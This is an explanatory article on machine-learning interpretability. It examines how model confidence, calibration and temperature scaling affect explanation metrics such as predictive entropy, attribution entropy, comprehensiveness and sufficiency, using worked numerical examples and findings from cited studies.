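# Model Confidence and Understandability in Explanation Metrics

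## What are confidence, calibration and understandability?

Interpretability research tries to explain what machine-learning models do, and why, in terms people can understand. Researchers need to tell good explanations from bad ones, and more interpretable models from less interpretable ones. Asking people is slow and expensive, so researchers often compute a score instead, and some of these scores improve when the model's predictions become more confident. Confidence is how strongly a model concentrates its probabilities on one answer. Understandability is how well a person can form a correct picture of what the model does and why. These definitions don't imply any link between the two, so only experiments can show whether they are linked.

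### From logits to probabilities

Take a classifier that sorts emails into work, personal and spam. For each email the network produces three raw scores, one per class, which researchers call logits. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The model answers "work", and its confidence is 0.665.

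Confidence ignores how the rest of the probability falls. Predictive entropy counts all of it:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

With base-2 logarithms, entropy is measured in bits. It is zero when one class has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum of $\log_2 K$ when the $K$ classes share the probability equally. For the email, the three terms are 0.391, 0.497 and 0.313, which add up to 1.20 bits out of a possible 1.58. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, divide entropy by its maximum so that the scale runs from 0 to 1. On that scale, the email's entropy is 0.76.

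A language model does the same calculation at every step, with the preceding text as its input and each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary as a class. Researchers also estimate a language model's confidence by asking it for a percentage, or by sampling several answers and counting how many agree.

### Calibration and temperature scaling

Neither confidence nor entropy depends on the right answer. A model can be 99% confident and wrong every time. Calibration adds the missing comparison, and Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the usual illustration: if a model makes 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right. Perfect calibration means that this holds at every level of confidence $p$:

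$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

No finite sample can settle that for every $p$. Researchers therefore sort predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its share of correct answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. Here is an invented model with 1,000 predictions and five equal bins, of which the lowest two are empty:

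| Confidence | Predictions | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4–0.6 | 100 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 200 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.09 | 0.018 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 700 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.098 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.118. The model is overconfident in every occupied bin, and most of the error comes from the top bin, where the predictions are concentrated.

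Guo and colleagues found much the same pattern in the image classifiers of their day. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.5%, while a five-layer network of an older design had 4.9%. They traced the difference to training. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower its training loss by raising its probabilities, and a large network has more capacity to do so. Language models, by contrast, are fairly well calibrated after pretraining, according to *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026), but fine-tuning by reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning both damage that calibration.

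To correct miscalibration, Guo and colleagues recommended temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one number $T$. Engineers choose $T$ using labelled examples held out from training. With $T = 2$, the email's top probability falls from 0.665 to 0.506 and its entropy rises to 1.47 bits. With $T = 0.5$, the top probability is 0.867 and the entropy is 0.64 bits. The order of the classes never changes, so the answer stays "work" and accuracy does not change. On the 110-layer network, temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%.

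Mattei and Loureiro prove that raising the temperature $T$ never lowers a classifier's entropy on a given input, and that temperature scaling is the only linear rescaling of the logits that never changes the classifier's answer. The entropy result can fail for generated text, because language models apply the temperature token by token. In their two-token toy model, a higher temperature can lower the entropy of the whole sequence by shifting probability towards a first token after which the second is nearly certain. For classifiers, though, temperature changes confidence without changing the answers, which makes it useful for testing explanation metrics.

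### Calibration without discrimination

A calibrated model can still be useless for telling good answers from bad ones. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) gives a simple example of a model that gets 30% of questions right and reports 30% confidence on every one. Its ECE is close to zero, but its confidence doesn't help a reviewer choose which answers to check. Höltgen (2026) explains in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* that calibration determines how many events to expect, but not which ones will occur.

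This model lacks discrimination, the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. The common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes AUROC as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Because this model's confidence is constant, its AUROC is 0.5, the same as chance.

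A formula in *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023) shows how the two qualities combine. Let $Y$ be 1 when an answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, and let $f$ be the confidence. Then

$$E[(Y-f)^2] = \mathrm{Var}(Y) - \mathrm{Var}(E[Y \mid f]) + E[(f - E[Y \mid f])^2]$$

$\mathrm{Var}(Y)$ depends only on the model's accuracy. The subtracted term, sharpness, grows as confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and the added term is the penalty for miscalibration. The model that always reports 30% has an error of 0.21 − 0 + 0 = 0.21. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) describes the opposite case, a model that gives every positive case slightly more than 0.5 and every negative case slightly less. If "positive" means "answered correctly", that model ranks perfectly. At 30% accuracy, its error is about 0.21 − 0.21 + 0.25 = 0.25, which is higher than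 the error of the model that always reports 30%, even though that model doesn't rank answers at all.

Something close to this happens with real language models. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared confidence signals from small Qwen2.5 models, an older open-weight family, on 842 test items. Confidence stated in words looked better calibrated than agreement among sampled answers, with an ECE of 0.037 against 0.070. But its ECE was low because the stated confidence clustered near the overall accuracy of 28%, and agreement among sampled answers had twice the resolution (another name for sharpness).

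Recalibration does not usually fix a poor confidence ranking. Any strictly increasing adjustment of confidence keeps the ranking, and therefore AUROC, unchanged. Temperature scaling is such an adjustment for two classes. With three or more, it can reorder some inputs because the new confidence also depends on how the remaining probability is split among the other classes.

### What it takes to understand a model

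Understandability has no agreed formula. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) found that researchers used "interpretable" to mean several different things, which he divided into transparency and post-hoc explanation. Transparency concerns how a model works. Post-hoc explanations, such as a sentence justifying an answer, draw further information from a trained model but may not show how it works.

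Transparency can apply to a whole model, its parts or its training procedure. A whole model is simulatable, in Lipton's strict sense, if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning. A training procedure is algorithmically transparent if, for instance, someone can prove that it converges to a unique solution. A linear model with ten thousand features has a transparent training procedure, but nobody can hold the whole model in mind, and a compact neural network may be easier to work through.

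Lipton also argued that ordinary evaluation metrics need only predictions and correct labels, so people who ask for interpretability as well presumably want something those metrics don't measure. This argument applies directly to confidence-based scores such as predictive entropy, which needs even less information than accuracy because it can be computed without labels. Entropy and understandability may still be related, but anyone who uses one to measure the other needs to show that they are.

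Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, made a related distinction between uncertainty and incompleteness. An estimate of a missile's position may be uncertain, but engineers can quantify the uncertainty and reason with it. People need explanations when the problem statement leaves something out, such as a standard of fairness that nobody has managed to write down, and a more precise probability does not supply what is missing.

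They also proposed ways to test understanding. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and says what would have to change for the model to give a different one. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran both kinds of test, but in the counterfactual one they altered the input themselves and asked people to predict the model's new output. They call a model simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs. This definition is looser than Lipton's because the person doesn't have to repeat the model's arithmetic, and it can be measured as the share of outputs the person predicts correctly.

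The goal is to predict the model's answer, which may differ from the correct one. Hase and Bansal therefore balanced their test cases between the model's correct and incorrect answers. Otherwise, anyone who knew the task could predict an accurate model's answers well without understanding the model. The same problem arises when language models stand in for people. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found that these models can score well by solving the task themselves, with the explanation making little difference.

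### Faithful and plausible explanations

Many of the explanations that researchers score are attributions, which give each input feature, such as a word or a pixel, a number for how much it contributed to the prediction. If a model classifies the review "a dull film with one good song" as negative, an attribution might give "dull" a large number and the other words small ones.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call such an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning behind the model's output, and plausible if it convinces people. They consider it dangerous to confuse the two. A judge who reads a convincing but false explanation of why a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend may be worse off than a judge with no explanation.

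Their invented example shows how much the two can differ. A system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions improve, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. The highlights are in effect a confidence signal presented as an explanation, and a test that measured only the users' decisions would count them as an explanation.

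### Two models that separate the properties

One model can be more confident than another but harder to understand. For example, suppose two small models label customer messages "complaint" or "other". Model A answers "complaint" if the message contains the word "refund" and "other" otherwise, always with probability 0.6. Model B uses a hash function, which turns the message into a number with no visible relation to its content. It answers "complaint" if the number is odd and "other" if it is even, always with probability 0.999. If interpretability were scored as one minus entropy, Model B would score higher because it is more confident, even though Model A's rule is easier to understand (published measures are more elaborate).

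| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the answer | one-line rule | opaque hash |
| Probability of the answer | 0.6 | 0.999 |
| Entropy | 0.971 bits | 0.011 bits |
| One minus entropy | 0.03 | 0.99 |
| New answers a person can predict | all, given the rule | about half, by guessing |

The score ranks the models in the wrong order. B is also a rule, but a person who patiently computed its answers from the code still could not say why one message counts as a complaint and another does not. Changing a single letter could also flip the answer.

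Temperature scaling shows the same effect in a single model. Dividing A's logits by 0.059 raises its probability from 0.6 to 0.999 and its score from 0.03 to 0.99, without changing its rule or any of its answers. If A is right on 60% of messages, it was perfectly calibrated before the scaling, which improved its score but made it overconfident by 40 percentage points.

### Why the link is tempting all the same

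The pair is artificial, so it does not show that the two properties are unrelated in trained networks. The best reason to expect a connection is that borderline cases tend to confuse people too. A blurred photograph that might show a cat or a dog should split a model's probabilities and leave a person unsure. If so, people would find the model's answer easy to follow when its probabilities have low entropy.

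For *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), Riedler, Orth and colleagues asked groups of five annotators whether one statement follows from another and how sure they were, on a scale from 1 to 6. The annotators were more confident when they agreed, averaging 5.39 on items where all five gave the same answer and 4.67 where they split three to two. The models' uncertainty was only weakly related to the people's. When an image replaced the first statement, the models' uncertainty generally rose, while people's confidence stayed about the same at a given level of agreement.

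For image classifiers, Singh and Pakrashi found rank correlations of 0.24 to 0.55 between a model's uncertainty and disagreement among human annotators. They also report that eight models agreed unanimously while the annotators did not on 50.4% of the images in CIFAR-10H, a photograph set with about 50 human judgments per image. That figure somewhat overstates the mismatch, because one dissenting vote among fifty breaks unanimity and eight models have fewer chances to dissent. The share is 33.5% on their facial expression data, where the comparison is fairer because each image has at most ten human votes.

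So the connection is weak to moderate. It also concerns doubt about the correct label, which differs from doubt about the model. For example, someone who has watched a classifier for an hour may not know whether a face shows fear or surprise, but still know that the classifier will output "surprise".

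## Which interpretability measures reward low entropy, and entropy of what?

Entropy applies to any set of shares that add up to one. Researchers have measured interpretability using the entropy of a model's probabilities for its possible answers, of an observer's probabilities for what the model will answer, and of the shares of importance that an explanation gives to words or pixels. Only the first of these entropies falls whenever the model becomes more confident.

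### Predictive entropy in counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of an input that gets a different answer from the model. If a classifier predicts that a house is unlikely to sell for $300,000, the explanation might be the same house with better furnishings, which the classifier labels likely to sell at that price. Searching for such an input is much like searching for an adversarial example, a small change that makes a classifier give a wrong answer. A careless search may therefore produce a result that explains very little, such as an image of a 9 altered so that the classifier labels it 4 even though it still looks like a 9.

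Schut, Costabello and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties*, try to avoid this. They call a counterfactual interpretable if it is realistic (a likely member of its new class) and unambiguous (not a borderline case), and they link each property to a kind of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, so it should be low for inputs that resemble the training examples. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data, so it should be high where classes overlap. Predictive entropy includes both, and they use it as the interpretability term $h$ in their objective:

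$$x' = \arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda\, \ell(f, x', y') + h(x')$$

Here $x'$ is the counterfactual, $y'$ is the target class and $\lambda$ is a weight. The loss $\ell$ is the cross-entropy, $-\log p(y' \mid x')$, which falls as the classifier $f$ gives the target class more probability.

Cross-entropy reaches its minimum of zero when the target class has probability 1, and predictive entropy is also zero at that point. Schut and colleagues conclude that minimising the cross-entropy is enough, so they drop the term $h$. The most interpretable counterfactual is then the one that the classifier assigns to the target class with the most confidence.

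This argument is exact only at a probability of 1, which a softmax with finite logits never reaches. Below that, cross-entropy and entropy can rank candidates differently. For example, one candidate might have probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, with the target class first, and another 0.62, 0.19 and 0.19. The second has lower cross-entropy but higher entropy (1.34 bits versus 1.04). The difference hardly matters in practice because the algorithm optimizes for a very high target-class probability, where both quantities are small.

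The algorithm adapts a known adversarial attack. It starts from the original input and calculates how strongly each feature affects the cross-entropy. It then changes the most influential feature by a fixed amount and repeats. It stops when the target class reaches a probability of 0.99 or when it runs out of steps. For handwritten digits, each step changes one pixel by a fifth of its range, and no pixel changes more than five times. Users can set the algorithm to report failure if it never reaches the threshold.

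### How the authors tested it

Schut and colleagues scored realism with IM1, a metric that Van Looveren and Klaise introduced in 2019. It uses autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then rebuild it. An autoencoder trained only on 4s should rebuild a 4 well and other digits less well. IM1 divides the rebuilding error of the target class's autoencoder by that of the original class's autoencoder, so lower is better. The table gives the mean IM1 for the new method, the original adversarial attack and Van Looveren and Klaise's own method.

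| Data set | Adversarial attack | Van Looveren and Klaise | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.11 | 1.12 | 0.98 |
| Breast cancer | 1.06 | 2.81 | 0.89 |
| Boston housing | 1.50 | 2.55 | 0.85 |

The new method scored best on all three data sets, but its lead over Van Looveren and Klaise's method on the breast cancer data is doubtful because they had reported a much better score than Schut and colleagues could reproduce. The new method also made larger changes than the attack did, with a total pixel change of 38.3 compared with 14.4 on the digits.

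IM1 doesn't use the classifier's probabilities, so making the classifier more confident cannot improve a given image's score. The results are therefore some independent evidence that high-confidence counterfactuals resemble their target class. An image that both autoencoders rebuild equally well scores 1, though, and the score on the digits is barely below that, and it is hard to know whether a person would notice the improvement.

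Schut and colleagues did not ask people to judge the counterfactuals. They considered using experts, and acknowledge that this gives ground-truth data on human interpretability, but rejected it because it is hard to do at scale and too slow to repeat while tuning a method.

### What the threshold does with an overconfident classifier

The 0.99 threshold means different things for different classifiers. Suppose that a classifier's confidence in the target class depends only on the distance $d$ past the decision boundary:

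$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-kd}}$$

$k$ sets how quickly confidence rises with distance $d$ past the boundary, and acts as an inverse temperature. Confidence reaches 0.99 when $kd = \ln 99 \approx 4.6$, so the counterfactual must lie 4.6 units past the boundary with $k = 1$, but only 0.92 units with $k = 5$. The two classifiers have the same boundary, and their predicted classes match on every input.

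If the classifier with $k = 1$ is calibrated, an input at 0.92 has a probability of only 0.715 of belonging to the target class, which puts it much closer to the borderline cases that the method is supposed to avoid. The overconfident classifier still gives this input an entropy of 0.08 bits, the same as the calibrated classifier gives an input at 4.6. The search also stops about 3.7 units sooner with the overconfident classifier, so its counterfactual would score better on a measure that rewards small changes.

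Good calibration can count against a model. If the outcome is so noisy that no input has more than an 80% chance of belonging to the target class, a perfectly calibrated classifier will never assign that class a probability of 0.99. The algorithm, which is set to report failures, would then return no explanation.

Schut and colleagues took two steps that temper overconfidence. They averaged the predictions of 50 networks for the digits and 20 for the other data sets. If one network in 50 gives the target class a probability of zero, the average cannot exceed 0.98, so one such network is enough to keep the search going. They also trained the networks on adversarial examples, which tends to smooth their predictions.

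Their checks suggest that ensembling and adversarial training matter. The entropy of a single ordinary network did not separate real breast cancer records from random numbers, but the entropy of 50 adversarially trained networks clearly did. On the digits, IM1 improved as the ensemble grew to about ten networks, then levelled off. Adversarial training improved it further, although the explanations then changed more of the image. Still, the objective cannot detect poor calibration. If every network is overconfident in the same direction, their average will be too.

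### Separating the two kinds of uncertainty

Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, build on this work but argue that a single total is too crude. A higher probability for the target class does not necessarily make a counterfactual plausible or distinct from other classes. A linear classifier, for instance, becomes more confident as an input moves away from the boundary, even in a region with no training data, so it could assign a very high probability to its prediction for a house with forty bathrooms.

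They split the uncertainty of an ensemble of $z$ models, where model $i$ gives the probabilities $h_i(x)$ and $H$ is entropy:

$$\underbrace{H\!\left(\frac{1}{z}\sum_i h_i(x)\right)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{z}\sum_i H(h_i(x))}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \text{epistemic}$$

If two models answer a yes-or-no question and both give "yes" a probability of 0.5, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If one gives 0.99 and the other 0.01, the total is still 1 bit, but 0.92 bits are epistemic because the models disagree. The first input looks ambiguous and the second unfamiliar. Sokol and colleagues ask for low epistemic uncertainty to make a counterfactual plausible and low aleatoric uncertainty to make it distinct.

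They tested these definitions on nine tabular data sets with six automatic metrics. Limiting epistemic uncertainty directly produced more plausible counterfactuals than maximising the target probability alone, which supports the split. For distinctness, definitions that used only epistemic uncertainty scored somewhat better than those that included aleatoric uncertainty, although aleatoric uncertainty is supposed to capture ambiguity. They point out that the distinctness metric is flawed because it can reward counterfactuals close to the decision boundary, which are the least distinct.

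Another of their metrics, validity, is one minus the probability the classifier assigns to the target class, and lower values are better. Making the classifier more confident could therefore improve validity without changing the counterfactuals.

Splitting uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts doesn't correct overconfidence either. If two models agree on a probability of 0.8 and a lower temperature pushes both to 0.99, the aleatoric uncertainty falls from 0.72 to 0.08 bits and the epistemic uncertainty stays at zero, so the same input now looks unambiguous. If the models instead disagree, at 0.7 and 0.3, pushing them to 0.99 and 0.01 raises the epistemic uncertainty from 0.12 to 0.92 bits, so the overconfidence at least shows up as disagreement.

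Low predictive entropy is a reasonable sign that a counterfactual is a clear example of its class, if the model is well calibrated and tends to be uncertain about the same cases people are. It is a much weaker sign that people understand how the model decides.

### An observer's uncertainty about the model

Mukhopadhyay (2018), in *A Theory of Diagnostic Interpretation in Supervised Classification*, also equates full interpretability with zero entropy, but means something quite different. The theory has two models. Model A is known and stands in for a radiologist, and model B is a black box that classifies medical images. A sends images to B and adjusts its own rules to match B's decisions. Interpretability is the share of A's initial uncertainty about B that this process removes:

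$$I = \frac{H_{\text{before}} - H_{\text{after}}}{H_{\text{before}}}$$

In a toy example, the two models classify 34 tiny black-and-white images and disagree on four of them. The entropy of a disagreement with probability 4/34 is 0.52 bits. After A changes its rules to match B on those four images, the entropy is zero and $I$ is 1.

This calculation doesn't depend on B's confidence or accuracy. $I$ would be the same whether B gave the same answers with a probability of 0.6 or 0.999. This measure is closer to simulatability than predictive entropy is, because it concerns how well something outside the model can anticipate the model's answers. A natural extension is to take the entropy of a prediction given what a human user already knows.

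The weakness is that A can reach a perfect score by memorising. A table of 34 answers would give $I = 1$ for any black box, even one that chose its answers by an opaque hash. In a larger experiment, a simple linear classifier learned to match a neural network on 4,068 images within two rounds of retraining. But the network could receive any of $2^{256}$ images, and Mukhopadhyay admits that the experiment gives very little assurance about the rest. Mukhopadhyay leaves for future work the question of whether the score agrees with radiologists' own sense of understanding.

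### Attribution entropy

Most uses of entropy in explanation metrics concern attributions. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, want attributions to be faithful, stable under small changes to the input, and simple. To measure complexity, they turn the attribution $a_i$ of each feature into a share of the total and take the entropy of the shares:

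$$p_i = \frac{|a_i|}{\sum_j |a_j|}, \qquad C = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

In the seven-word review "a dull film with one good song", the entropy is 0.81 bits if "dull" has three quarters of the importance and "good" has the rest, and 2.81 bits if all seven words share it equally. Lower entropy counts as better because people can't take in much information at once, and one or two highlighted words are quicker to read than seven. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still uses this measure to judge how easy explanations are to understand.

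Bhatt and colleagues note that a complex explanation may still be faithful, and they don't treat simplicity as enough on its own. One of their examples, which has two features, shows why simplicity and faithfulness need separate scores. One explanation gives all the importance to the first feature, and another gives it all to the second. Both have zero entropy, the best possible score, even though they contradict each other. The average of the two explanations has the highest possible entropy.

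Attribution entropy is also largely separate from the model's confidence, because dividing by the total removes the scale. In a linear classifier, each word adds some amount to the logit. Doubling every amount makes the model more confident but leaves each word's share unchanged. (This doesn't hold for every attribution method, since some measure changes in the probability itself.) The two entropies can therefore point in opposite directions, as in this example of a two-class linear model applied to two messages:

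| | Message 1 | Message 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions to the logit | one word, 0.2 | ten words, 0.5 each |
| Confidence | 0.55 | 0.993 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.99 bits | 0.06 bits |
| Attribution entropy | 0 bits | 3.32 bits |

The explanation for message 1 is as concentrated as possible, although the model is close to guessing. For message 2, the model is almost certain because ten weak clues all favour the same answer, but the explanation is spread as evenly as possible across the ten words. A paper that reports "low entropy" without naming the distribution could be describing either case.

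### Does a concentrated explanation help people?

Mehdi and Tiwary (2024), in *Thermodynamics-inspired Explanations of Artificial Intelligence*, apply the same formula to surrogates, simple linear models that imitate a black box around one input. They call the entropy of a surrogate's weights its "interpretation entropy" and divide it by its maximum so that it runs from 0 to 1. They motivate the measure with two equally accurate linear models that have six features each. Two features dominate in the first model, while the second spreads its weight more evenly. Counting parameters gives both the same complexity, but Mehdi and Tiwary consider the first much easier for a person to interpret.

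The chosen surrogate minimises $U + \theta S$ rather than $S$ alone, where $S$ is the interpretation entropy, $U$ is one minus the strength of the correlation between the surrogate and the black box, and $\theta$ sets the balance between them. The $U$ term penalises a surrogate that is simple only because it doesn't reflect the black box's behaviour.

The example is plausible, but it doesn't generalise to every linear model, although they claim the measure does. A checklist that gives one point for each of six symptoms has equal weights and therefore the worst possible interpretation entropy. A nurse could still learn it in a minute and apply it without a calculator. A model with weights of 0.83, 0.11, 0.03, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 has a much better score but is harder to remember. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) raises the general worry that entropy is convenient to compute but may not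 match how people think of complexity.

Comparisons between methods can also go wrong when the methods score different numbers of features. Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2025), in *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses*, introduce ConceptX, which estimates how much each content word in a prompt influences a language model's response. It removes or replaces words and measures how far the meaning of the response shifts. They compare it with TokenSHAP, an earlier method that scores every token, and with random scores. These are some of the mean entropies they report across three language models:

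| Prompts | Random | TokenSHAP | ConceptX (removal) | ConceptX (neutral replacement) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions | 2.47 | 2.39 | 1.40 | 1.39 |
| Film reviews | 2.20 | 2.19 | 1.11 | 1.16 |
| Harmful prompts | 2.65 | 2.59 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Gender-bias prompts | 3.07 | 3.03 | 1.60 | 1.61 |

Amara and colleagues conclude that ConceptX's explanations are more focused and well suited to human decisions. But ConceptX skips words such as "the" and "is", and scoring fewer words lowers the maximum entropy. One of their prompts, "You are a woman. Describe an ideal CEO.", has eight words, of which at most four are content words. Equal scores give 3 bits over eight words and 2 bits over four, so leaving out half the words lowers the entropy by 1 bit even if the scores contain no information about the model. The table doesn't correct for this. It would be fairer to compare ConceptX with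 random scores restricted to content words, or to divide each entropy by its maximum.

The same paper has evidence that lower-entropy explanations can be worse at identifying the words that most affect predicted sentiment. The researchers removed the top-ranked word from film reviews, using attributions for the language model Gemma-3-4B. Removing TokenSHAP's choices shifted the predicted sentiment by 0.333 on average, compared with 0.281 for ConceptX with removal, whose explanations had about half the entropy. ConceptX probably did worse because it leaves out words such as "not" and "no", which can reverse a sentence's meaning. With another model, Mistral-7B, ConceptX did slightly better, at 0.247 against 0.236.

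Noise can lower attribution entropy as well. In *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis*, Maeß, Montavon and colleagues (2025) studied heat maps, which show the attribution of each pixel in an image. They put the attributions for all of a model's outputs into a matrix and derived two qualities from its singular values, which describe how strongly the matrix stretches different inputs. Stability means that irrelevant fluctuations don't dominate the map, and sensitivity means that different outputs get different maps.

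One of the methods they tested, SmoothGrad, averages a model's gradients over several noisy copies of an image. With very little smoothing, its maps were highly unstable but had low entropy, and the least smoothing gave it its best entropy score on both sets of images. The researchers traced this to the division by the total. If a few pixels have extremely strong noise, every other pixel's share becomes tiny, and the map looks concentrated.

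In an invented example, a map of 100 pixels with equal attributions has an entropy of 6.64 bits. If noise raises one pixel's attribution to 900 times that of the others, the entropy drops to about 1.1 bits, even though the noise has only made the map less reliable. Maeß and colleagues still regard entropy as a fairly broad measure of quality, because it also penalises maps that spread importance over too many pixels to distinguish one class from another. For another method, layer-wise relevance propagation, entropy favoured intermediate settings, as their own metric did.

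The most direct check is to compare attribution entropy with simulatability on the same explanations. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) does this for BERT and BART, two older language models, on two tasks that involve comparing pieces of text. The explanations scored single tokens, pairs of tokens, or pairs of phrases. To measure simulatability, Sun et al. trained a second model to predict the original model's answers with the help of each explanation.

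Explanations that used single tokens or pairs of phrases had similar attribution entropies, both lower than that of explanations that used pairs of tokens. By this measure, the first two should be about equally easy to understand, but pairs of phrases gave the best simulatability in 9 of 12 comparisons, raising the second model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, by up to 7.9 points out of 100. Sun and colleagues credit the extra context in a phrase, which attribution entropy doesn't measure. However, the second model was a neural network, and they ran no test with people.

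## Why do explanation scores change when only the model's confidence changes?

Attribution entropy depends only on how an explanation divides importance among the features, so it doesn't test whether the top-ranked features affect the model's answer. To test that, researchers usually remove words or pixels and measure how far the model's probability falls. Changing the temperature changes the probabilities, so it can alter this score even when the explanation and the model's answers stay the same.

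### How erasure-based metrics work

Suppose a model classifies a review as negative with probability 0.88, and an explanation picks out "dull" as the most important word. A researcher can delete "dull" and see whether the model loses confidence, or delete everything else and see whether the model keeps it. In 2020, DeYoung and colleagues named these two tests comprehensiveness and sufficiency. If $x$ is the input, $R$ is the set of selected features and $p$ is the probability of the class that the model chose for the full input, then

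$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \text{ without } R), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(R \text{ alone})$$

High comprehensiveness is good because it means the model needed the selected words. Sufficiency is the drop in confidence when the model sees only those words, so a low value is good. It is negative if the model is more confident with the selected words alone than with the whole text.

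Both scores depend on how many features $R$ contains, so researchers usually average over several sizes, such as the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) takes this further. It removes the $N$ features one at a time, in the order the explanation ranks them, and averages the drops:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[p(x) - p(x \text{ without the first } i \text{ features})\big]$$

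*DocXEval* (2026), which evaluates explanations for models that read documents, still uses this metric. It computes the metric with the most important features removed first, with the least important removed first, and with features removed in random order. A good explanation should give large drops when the most important features are removed first and small drops when the least important are removed first.

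Deletion and insertion scores use the same measurements. A deletion curve plots the probability as features are removed, most important first. A small area under the curve is good because it means the model's confidence fell sharply early on. An insertion curve starts from an empty input and adds the features back, so a large area is good. The deletion area is roughly the starting probability minus the AOPC. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) compares each deletion curve with one for words removed in random order, partly because a text with missing words is unlike anything in the training data.

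Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, tried to reduce that problem by hiding part of each word's internal representation, in proportion to its importance, instead of deleting whole words. Ordinary comprehensiveness ranked a real attribution above a random one in 39% of pairs, and the softer version did so in 53%. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* nonetheless describes comprehensiveness and sufficiency as the common tests of faithfulness for highlighted words, and recommends reading them alongside other measures.

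The two tests can also disagree. For example, a model might give a score of 0.7 if either of two words is present, and add 0.3 if a third word is. With all three present, the score is 1. An explanation that selects the first word has a sufficiency of 0.3 and a comprehensiveness of 0, because the score stays at 1 as long as the second word remains. An explanation that selects the third word has a sufficiency of 0.7 and a comprehensiveness of 0.3. Sufficiency therefore favours the first explanation, while comprehensiveness favours the second.

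*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that such reversals are possible among three common metrics, including these two. The paper argues that "faithful" leaves several choices open, and that evaluators have to justify those choices for their setting. Its framework allows the measured score to be either a probability or a logit, and that choice matters a great deal when the temperature changes.

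### Doubling the logits

With two classes, only the difference between the logits matters. This difference is the log-odds $z$, and the probability is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Doubling every logit, which is the same as setting the temperature to 0.5, doubles $z$ but does not change the model's decision on the full text or any shortened version of it.

Here are three cases. In the third, taken from *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026), two redundant cues support the same answer, and removing one lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8.

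| Test | Log-odds | Drop in probability | Log-odds, doubled | Drop, doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the top features (higher is better) | 2 → 0 | 0.381 | 4 → 0 | 0.482 |
| Keep only the top features (lower is better) | 2 → 1 | 0.150 | 4 → 2 | 0.101 |
| Remove one redundant cue (higher is better) | 4.5 → 2.8 | 0.046 | 9 → 5.6 | 0.004 |

The sharper model scores better in the first two cases. In the third, its comprehensiveness falls by more than 90%, although the removed cue accounts for the same proportion of the evidence as before.

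Whether sharpening increases or decreases the drop depends on the model's probabilities before and after removing the features. If removal changes the model's answer or leaves it exactly undecided, sharpening always increases the drop, because the probability before removal rises towards 1 while the probability after removal falls or stays at 0.5. If the answer stays the same, both probabilities eventually approach 1 and the drop shrinks towards 0. Setting the derivative to zero shows that once both probabilities are above about 0.82, further sharpening always makes the drop smaller. When a saturated model keeps its answer, the smaller drop makes comprehensiveness look worse and sufficiency look better.

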